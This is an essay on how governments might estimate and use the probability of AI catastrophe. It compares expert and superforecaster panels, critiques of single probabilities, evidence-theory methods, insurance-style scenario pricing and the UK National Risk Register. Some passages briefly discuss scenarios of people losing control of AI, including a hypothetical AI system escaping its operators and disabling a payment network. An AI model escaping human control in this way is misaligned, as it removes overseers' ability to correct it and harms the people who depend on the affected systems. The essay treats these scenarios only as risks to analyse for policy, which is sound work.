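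The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The LEAP question covers every way AI might cause the event, while the Delphi figure covers one risk out of 24. LEAP requires only 50 deaths and the Delphi study more than a million, and the financial threshold is about $100 billion in both. Any single AI disaster that qualifies for the Delphi study would therefore also qualify for LEAP. If the two panels held the same beliefs and counted only single disasters, the Delphi figure would have to be lower. It is higher, so the Delphi experts must have been more worried or have included harm that LEAP left out, and probably both.

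### Where the gap comes from

The severity threshold has the largest effect on the low figures. The tournament counted only events that killed at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is roughly 800 times the Delphi threshold. Saeri and colleagues give this as a reason the tournament's figures were so much lower than theirs. They also describe their results as broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That can't apply to the tournament, because their 21.5% is about 60 times the 0.35% estimated by the tournament's AI experts.

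A lower threshold can also produce figures well above the Delphi ones. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In a copy of the page from January 2025, the median of 135 forecasters was 75%. The death threshold is higher than LEAP's, but the financial threshold is $1 billion rather than $100 billion, and a failure of that size is much easier to imagine.

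The estimates also differ because LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi study allowed harm to build up gradually. This difference can matter a lot for cybercrime. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert expects annual losses to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion by 2031, which implies roughly $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI would account for only part of that total. Still, someone who adds up losses over five years could reasonably expect AI-enabled crime to come near the Delphi threshold without any single attack that would count for LEAP.

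The Delphi threshold also includes intangible harm, while LEAP asked about political harm separately. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A Delphi participant with similar fears could assign points to the catastrophic level for power centralisation, but a peaceful shift to authoritarian rule would not count towards LEAP's estimate of a deadly or costly event.

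The choice of respondents had a large effect in 2022, when experts and superforecasters answered the same question about 2030 and their medians differed 35-fold. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, points out that participants who were more worried about AI were also more worried about dangers that seem unrelated to it, and concludes that experts are probably too pessimistic. People inclined to expect disaster may choose to study it, while superforecasters who are too optimistic in general will find out when their forecasts fail.

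His conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation alone. People who think societies cope badly with shocks would give higher estimates for several kinds of catastrophe, and they might be right. In 2026, superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a higher chance than the experts did, so they are no longer the less worried group about every AI risk. The Delphi study had no superforecaster group, and part of the gap may come from its use of means instead of medians.

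Hadshar also lists rewards for accuracy among the features that set the tournament apart from expert surveys. Because outcomes in 2050 or 2100 were too far off to use for rewards, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030, which scored participants on how closely they predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters. The best scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.03% among the five top-scoring AI experts, compared with 0.35% among all the AI experts.

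That is a good reason to prefer the low figures only if skill at predicting other people's opinions carries over to predicting catastrophes, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Five people are also a very small group. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

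The wording and format of a question can change people's answers even when its meaning stays the same. The institute asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5%. When it gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Specialists are probably less easily swayed, but the Delphi study's 100-point format may have raised their answers. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance would have had to give it a hundredth of a point, and someone who began with an even split across the five levels would have put 20 points on the catastrophic one. Nobody has measured the format's effect on the averages. Researchers could do so by giving half of a new panel the same definitions but asking them directly for the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

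### How well forecasters have predicted AI so far

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of these questions concerned AI performance. Three were about tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

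| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, assigning the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. But the four results are not independent evidence, because all of them depended on rapid improvement in the same kind of AI model. The experts may also simply expect technology to advance quickly, a tendency that made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

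Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or that the current trend will continue. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. A government should therefore ask for a trend projection alongside any panel's forecast of what AI will be able to do.

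More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader noted in a comment below the article that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the scores.

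The next example is based on more problems. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when its survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

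Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

In the tournament, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and views on long-term risk, so a government can't use forecasters' records to decide which group's catastrophe estimate to trust. But because forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, the government has reason to put more weight on LEAP's rapid scenario than their past expectations would suggest. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%.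 Getting from 1% to the Delphi figures requires a different definition of catastrophe or a different view of how dangerous capable AI would be.

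## Objections to using a single probability in policy

A government that wants one figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 can choose anything from 0.01% to more than 20%, depending on the panel and the definition. Some scholars think it should use none of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts because nobody has given a sceptic good reason to believe any particular figure. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to academics or companies forecasting human extinction from AI.

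### Why extinction forecasts are hard to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class of similar past events that could support a probability. A car insurer that compares a driver with a different group of similar drivers might change its estimate of accident risk by 20%, which it can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn much from any of these about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

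A good theory can help scientists estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an asteroid must be to raise enough dust to destroy world agriculture. No such theory exists for AI risk, because the unknowns are technological progress and government policy. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help them estimate whether people would stay in control.

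Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI system cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wiped out humanity. Superforecasters are trained to weigh evidence well, but that training can't help them much when there is so little evidence.

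Their other argument is that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the companies and users who lose out are entitled to ask why. "A panel's average was 10%" is a poor answer if the panel can't explain the 10%.

By this standard, a survey that only averages researchers' answers "is misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". The Delphi study does better, since it published many of the reasons individual experts wrote for their high or low scores, but those reasons don't show how anyone got from the evidence to 21.5%.

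### Can a track record replace an explanation?

People can reasonably trust a weather forecast without an explanation if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could justify the same trust in forecasts of very rare events.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, assess a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she answers "1%" for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better, and on the rarest events G overstates the probability by a factor of 10,000 or more. How many forecasts would give F a 95% chance of outscoring G?

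The answer depends on the scoring rule. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let ε be G's floor of 1%, or 0.01. The calculation has three steps:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the list.
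2. On those events F's average advantage is roughly ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Over the whole list it is therefore about ε² (one in 10,000) or ε³ (one in a million).
3. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*). To detect an advantage of size *d*, that error must be smaller than *d*, which requires *N* to be on the order of 1/*d*².

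It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to detect that a forecaster overstates rare risks. Nobody will ever make that many, so a forecaster could overstate these risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

The result is less general than it looks because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different sets of events. Most of the noise therefore comes from one of them getting luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, they score identically on everything above 1% and that noise cancels. The same assumptions then require only about 100,000 forecasts under either rule, about 1,000 of them for events below 1%. Collecting that many is still infeasible for AI catastrophes, but it is feasible for rare events that have many chances to occur, such as failures of individual machines.

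The example also concerns probabilities below 1%, and the Delphi estimates are far higher. Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability to events that happen 5% of the time. Out of 40 such events, about two would happen instead of the eight she expects. If 20% were correct, a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time, so 40 questions are enough to expose an error of that size. But it is hard to find 40 questions similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to be informative.

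Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules may push forecasts upwards. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, while one who says 1% receives almost none if it doesn't. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, her best answer is the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. This isn't necessarily a distortion, because an official who wants to calculate expected harm needs that average.

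### Applying the argument to cyberattacks and fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about extinction. Their argument is weaker for many of the catastrophes in the Delphi study, which are much closer to things that already happen.

| Objection | Extinction from AI | Cyber and fraud losses by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No similar past cases | Strong | Weak for total losses, stronger for AI's share of them |
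| No theory to deduce from | Strong | Moderate, because attackers change their methods |
| No way to measure skill | Strong | Weak, because forecasts of annual losses can be checked each year |
| Duty to justify costly rules | Strong | Depends on the cost of the rule |

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology criticizes single probabilities, but in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) he accepts that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace the chain of events behind them. A forecaster who predicts annual fraud losses gets a result every year, and after a few years an official can compare her forecasts with those from a simple trend line.

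The data are much worse at showing how much of the harm AI causes. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 and judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. Theft of data and passwords also increased, but they think AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They warn that better detection may explain some of the growth in recorded attacks. Fraud, by contrast, is undercounted because embarrassed victims often don't report it.

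Extrapolation is also risky. Forecasting a single $100 billion cyberattack means reasoning from smaller attacks, as scientists do with asteroids, but criminals, unlike asteroids, adapt to defences. A probability for total cyber losses in 2028 can therefore have a decent basis in data, while a probability for one AI-driven attack of that size remains largely a matter of judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's economic effects and of technical milestones, as long as the outcome is well defined and relevant. Their example of a bad milestone is a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it meant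 little for policy. They also accept that the less burdensome a policy is, the less its forecasts need to satisfy every reasonable person. A forecast of fraud, for example, might justify a public warning campaign even if it could not justify a ban.

### What happens if officials refuse to use a number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs £100 million and would halve the chance of a £10 billion loss. On cost alone, it is worth buying only if that chance is above 2%. A minister who rejects it as poor value is acting as if the chance is lower, even if she has never named a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on unstated estimates when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, since that is a claim about how a probability would change.

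This reply doesn't work if the minister rejects the measure because she thinks she has no right to impose the burden when the evidence is so thin. Her refusal would then not show how likely she thinks the loss is.

A commenter on the essay made a stronger objection, that estimates too unreliable to justify restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

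The essay's reason for treating the two cases differently is that people who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom should have to defend those estimates. This is a reasonable default, but it assumes that inaction imposes nothing on anyone. The public hasn't agreed to be exposed to an unsafe AI system, and a reasonable person can reject the belief that the danger is small. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strongest against very burdensome rules, such as a halt to AI development, and much weaker against a duty to test models or report accidents.

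Numbers also make disagreements visible, and two advisers who give them can say in advance how much a major AI-driven cyberattack would change their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people misread numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves techno-optimists. The confusion was real, but without the number nobody would have noticed it or known how worried she was.

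Another commenter raised a problem that none of these replies addresses. To judge how much a policy would reduce the risk, an official needs a baseline without the policy. For asteroids, the baseline is simply that nobody tries to deflect them. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable, partly because customers won't buy a product that ignores instructions, so it is hard to say what a world without mitigation would look like. The Delphi experts faced this difficulty in the business-as-usual scenario.

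### Reporting belief and plausibility

Lohn wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He argues that a probability mixes up randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides.

Picture a six-sided die that you have only partly examined. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know nothing about the other three. Three reasonable questions about the next roll have different answers:

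| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | Only one side definitely has a star |
| How far is a star still possible? | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have no star |
| What is the probability of a star? | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |

Lohn calls the first answer belief and the second plausibility, terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The gap between them, here 3/6, is the share of the question you know nothing about.

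An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The rest follows from them:

- belief = *C*
- plausibility = 1 − *N*, which equals *C* + *I*
- probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Lohn applies this to the 25% estimate from the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its tournament. Two very different states of mind produce the same 25%:

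| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 0.996 |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

Two experts may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2030 at 25%, but for different reasons. The first claims to understand the situation fully and sees the outcome as chance, like the spin of a wheel on which a quarter of the slots are catastrophes. More research wouldn't change her estimate, so an official who trusts her should spend the money on protection. The second can't rule out a catastrophe but has almost no evidence either way, so an official might do better to pay for more evidence and avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse.

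The same method could help to explain why the two groups' estimates in that study differed so much. Lohn shows that the concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% are mathematically compatible with an identical belief of 0.0005. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held these beliefs, and their arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

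The conversion to a probability is awkward because it divides the unknown part in the same ratio as the known part, however small the known part is. If the second expert finds slightly more evidence and his *C* rises from 0.001 to 0.002, with *N* unchanged, his probability rises from 25% to 40%. An expert with [0.25, 0, 0.75] would have a probability of 100%, although three-quarters of the question is unknown to her. Lohn thinks some people who say "25%" may mean this triplet, using "probability" for what he calls belief.

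Plausibility can also mislead, because a figure as alarming as 0.997 can simply mean that the expert knows nothing. Lohn notes that high plausibility figures may encourage more aggressive policy. They should do so only when someone has also considered how bad the outcome would be and what it would cost to prevent, since otherwise every poorly understood danger would look urgent.

### Combining several experts

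Officials usually have estimates from a panel of experts and need a way to combine them. Lohn's examples show how much the result depends on the method. If two experts say they are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, an analyst must first decide what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are all ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. Their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 0.32, which is higher than either expert's own figure (0.15 and 0.2). The combined plausibility is 1.

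If two experts assign weights of 0.15 and 0.2 to catastrophe and the rest of their weight to no catastrophe, their answers partly conflict. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule divides the conflict in proportion to the agreed weights and gives 0.042 for both. If the weight not assigned to catastrophe is instead treated as ignorance, the combined belief is 0.32. The same two answers can produce a combined belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on how that remaining weight is interpreted and which rule is used.

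Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. With a large panel, this assumption can produce absurd results. If ten experts each have a belief of 0.15 and assign the remaining 0.85 to ignorance, their combined belief is about 0.80. If all ten had read the same three reports, the calculation would count those reports ten times. The Delphi experts saw each other's comments between rounds, so they are clearly not independent.

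Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. It works like an average, so the result stays near the individual answers. In another example, the analyst trusts the two experts only 30% and treats the remaining 70% as ignorance, which lowers their beliefs to 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling these gives 0.052, while Dempster's rule gives 0.078.

Lohn concedes that these methods can produce paradoxes, that none is always right, and that asking experts for belief and plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". A government can get most of the benefit without the combination rules by publishing each expert's belief and plausibility next to the probability. Those answers would show whether a panel's 20% comes from people who think they know the odds or from people who are mostly guessing.

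### How the International AI Safety Report handles uncertainty

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Kapoor was one of its writers. Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The report contains no policy recommendations.

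Bengio and colleagues give no overall probability of catastrophe in their executive summary. For each risk, they describe the evidence, what has changed since the previous edition, what remains unknown and what makes the decision hard for policymakers. On loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it, they report that some experts consider extinction plausible and others do not. They attribute this to disagreement over what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. An official can investigate each of these questions separately, which makes them more useful than a median estimate of 5%.

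The authors do use numbers for narrower questions. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI development would soon speed up enough to fit six years of progress into two. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. For AI capabilities in 2030, however, they present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) without probabilities:

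- progress stalls, and AI still needs a lot of human help
- progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant
- progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month
- progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work

The authors call all four scenarios plausible. That is a good reason to prepare for more than one of them, but it isn't enough for a finance ministry to decide how to divide a budget. Officials who get four scenarios without weights may give each a 25% chance without saying so, and nobody has defended that forecast.

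The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. According to the report, understanding the risks will let institutions act in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. But it describes the likelihood of loss of control only as uncertain, so readers have to judge for themselves what response would be proportionate. The report also uses only evidence published before December 2025, so an official reading it in late 2026 has to account for nearly a year of later developments.

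### Asking insurers to price written scenarios

Another difficulty is that someone has to think of a catastrophe before anyone can estimate its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose writing detailed stories to move as many as possible from the third group to the second, and then having insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

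They base their approach on an exercise that US insurers already perform under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. One scenario describes a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It gives the time of day, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods the cloud would reach. No such attack has happened, but insurers must still estimate their losses for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

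For AI, an agency would write a scenario and send it to a group of underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the losses it would cause while tracking real events. The agency would combine the results into an updated estimate, publish it with the scenario and start again with a new scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it too convincing.

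The simplest version of their mathematics treats catastrophes as random events that each cause a random loss. The total loss over a period *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

where *n* is the number of events and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. A scenario that underwriters expect once in 200 years and that would cost £4 billion adds £20 million a year.

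This approach answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint because each number comes with a scenario that a citizen can read and dispute step by step. It also separates the chance of an event from the harm it would cause, which the Delphi study's severity scale did not do.

But the terrorism exercise is a precedent mainly for estimating losses, not probabilities. Insurers can use property values and payrolls to work out what an attack would cost if it happened. The probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate, and underwriters have no more records of such events than anyone else. Insurers who sell cover have a reason to be careful because they lose money when they get a probability wrong, but underwriters who only fill in a government form would not have that incentive.

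The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at 11:00 on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so the scenario is useful only as a stand-in for a wider class of similar attacks. Someone has to decide how wide that class is, which is the reference-class problem again. If two scenarios stand in for overlapping classes, adding their losses counts some disasters twice.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty. Even if every estimate is right and no scenarios overlap, the total leaves out any catastrophe nobody has thought of, so a government should treat it as a minimum.

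## National risk assessments in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK government already does much of what Carpenter and colleagues propose. It writes disaster scenarios, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and collects them in its classified National Security Risk Assessment. On 14 July 2026 it published the latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*. The register covers 95 risks, including floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and pandemics (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). AI has no entry of its own, because the government treats it as a long-term challenge that can make other disasters worse.

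### How the UK register scores a risk

Each risk belongs to the government department that handles the subject day to day. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on emergency planning, says this makes clear who is accountable for planning, response and recovery. After consulting experts, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for officials to use in planning. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes, and is not a prediction of what will probably happen. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

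The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once. For accidents and natural hazards, it looks five years ahead and relies on data, models and expert analysis. For malicious acts such as cyberattacks, it looks only two years ahead because these threats change faster. Officials weigh the attackers' intentions against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and express the result as a percentage.

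The department also scores the scenario's impact in seven areas: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It combines these into one impact score from 1 to 5. This score is separate from the likelihood score, so a risk can have a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives the likelihood bands and example indicators of impact.

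| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register calls an impact score of 5 "catastrophic". Its indicators for that level are more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, and an economic cost of tens of billions of pounds. The 2026 edition seems to use the same scale, since its figures for a "moderate" impact, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, match the third row. The scores mainly reflect harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

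Finally, panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the department's work. Each panel has an independent chair and can add missing information, point out uncertainty and correct scores that are inconsistent with those of other risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published an earlier method paper that lists groups for areas including cyber threats, natural hazards, economics and behavioural science. Each score also gets a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines extending from the risk's position on a chart.

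That chart, the risk matrix, plots likelihood against impact. Each band for likelihood or deaths starts at about five times the level of the band below. A 3% chance of 500 deaths and a 15% chance of 100 deaths both mean 15 expected deaths. The first scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the second scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. When impact is measured in deaths, a risk's position on the matrix is therefore a rough guide to its expected harm.

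The UK risk matrix is only a rough guide, because two risks in the same box can differ fivefold in likelihood. It also assesses malicious risks over two years and natural hazards over five, which distorts comparisons. A cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years falls in the 1% to 5% band. If the yearly risk stays constant, its chance over five years is about 7%, which would put a flood in the next band up. The common scale therefore makes malicious risks look less likely than they would over five years, although the government says it allows "like-for-like comparison".

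In the public version, the government groups some of the most sensitive risks together and plots the average of their scores. "Cyber attacks on infrastructure" is a single point on the matrix, so a severe scenario within the group may look milder than it is.

The scores can change between editions. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5 after further analysis found that it would disrupt essential services much more than expected. This moved the risk into the same box of the public matrix as a pandemic, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%. No other risk on the matrix has both a catastrophic impact and a likelihood that high.

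### AI as a chronic risk

The UK's National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually weaken the country's economy, security or way of life.

The register used to include chronic risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the government dropped them from its classified assessment in 2022, and therefore from the 2023 register, while it set up a separate process. In July 2025 the government published the result, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence".

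The analysis gives no probabilities because officials reasoned that probabilistic assessments work less well for risks that are spread across a whole system and last for many years. Instead, they reviewed the literature on each risk, held workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another.

This is a reasonable way to study something like the effect of AI on jobs, which doesn't happen on a single date. The analysis also shows organisations how to build their own scenarios by combining several risks. In its worked example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies try to hire more people to defend their systems, but too few people have the skills, so many companies remain exposed. A business can learn a lot from working through this scenario without knowing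 its probability.

As a result, a minister can't use the analysis to compare AI with a pandemic or a power cut. The analysis also describes the risks only as they stood when it was published. According to its foreword, a new edition will come out before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

AI affects the scores of acute risks. Whenever the government updates the register, each department must show how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute risks it is responsible for. The clearest case is cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to launch.

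According to Defence Online (2026), the government added seven risks to the 2026 register. Several are digital, including cyberattacks on data centres, water systems and the police. These three attacks each have a likelihood of 5% to 25% over two years and a moderate impact. In the data centre scenario, a sophisticated attack steals or disrupts data held at one or more sites. Recovery takes days to weeks, though restoring some of the data could take years. In the water scenario, malicious software stops a company from monitoring or controlling its equipment, and repairs could take several months.

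Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The guide's matrix puts its likelihood at 5% to 25% and its impact at 4, one level below catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine reports uncertainty ranges of 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact. The government can evidently score a technological risk even when its estimates are very uncertain.

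None of these scores shows how much of the risk comes from AI. If AI doubled the chance of an attack on a water company from 6% to 12%, the score would still be 4. A reader could see that the attack was a serious risk, but not that AI had increased it.

### The question of a loss-of-control scenario

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office on 25 February without committing to include them. He wrote that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already covers AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

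Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, gave related answers on 5 March. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts take the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously. Asked in another question how the department judged the adequacy of current risk modelling for the most capable AI systems, Narayan described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that researches such risks and works with companies to assess them, but didn't say whether the modelling was good enough.

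When the new register came out in July, the guide's account of its additions included no loss-of-control scenario. Officials may still have one, because the government doesn't publish everything in its classified assessment.

There is a good case for adding an entry for the sudden disasters AI might cause, even if AI itself is classed as a chronic risk. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the floods and heatwaves it makes worse have their own entries. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and disabled a payment network would likewise be a discrete event needing an emergency response.

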